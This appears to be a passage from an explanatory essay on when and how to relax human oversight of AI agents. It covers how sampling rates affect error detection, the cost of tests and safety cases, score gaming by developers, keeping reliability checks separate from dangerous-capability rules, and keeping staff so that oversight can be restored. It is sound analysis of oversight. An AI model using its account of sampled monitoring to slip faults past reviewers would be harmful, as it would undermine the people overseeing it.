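A reviewer who checks every action and catches half of the errors will notice a new fault after two errors on average. If she checks one action in ten, it takes 20 errors on average, and if she checks one in a hundred, it takes 200. An insurer can probably survive 20 wrong decisions on small claims and correct them afterwards. A company can't recover from 20 leaks of its customers' medical records, so it should wait much longer before reducing its checks, or keep a safeguard that doesn't depend on sampling.

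Oversight in steps has other drawbacks. Tests and safety cases require money and expert staff, which a small developer may lack, and each new model can make some of the evidence outdated. Rabanser and colleagues also warn that developers can improve their scores without fixing the underlying faults, and that companies may use good scores to justify releasing an agent too soon. But each month of unnecessary checking delays decisions for people who would have received correct ones.

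A good record on one ground for oversight isn't a reason to relax rules that rest on the other. If chatbots cited a million real cases in a row, Ana could stop checking citations, but Ben would have learned almost nothing about whether an agent would respect the limits of a bank's network. Politicians may not keep the two grounds separate. Rabanser and colleagues cite an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people around the world, which found that unreliability was the most common worry about AI. As systems improve, voters may lose interest in rules against dangerous capabilities just as those rules become more important.

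Any reduction in oversight also has to be reversible. An insurer that stops checking its AI agent's decisions can start again next week if it still employs people who know how to assess a claim. If it has dismissed them, it may discover a fault in the agent and have nobody who can take over.
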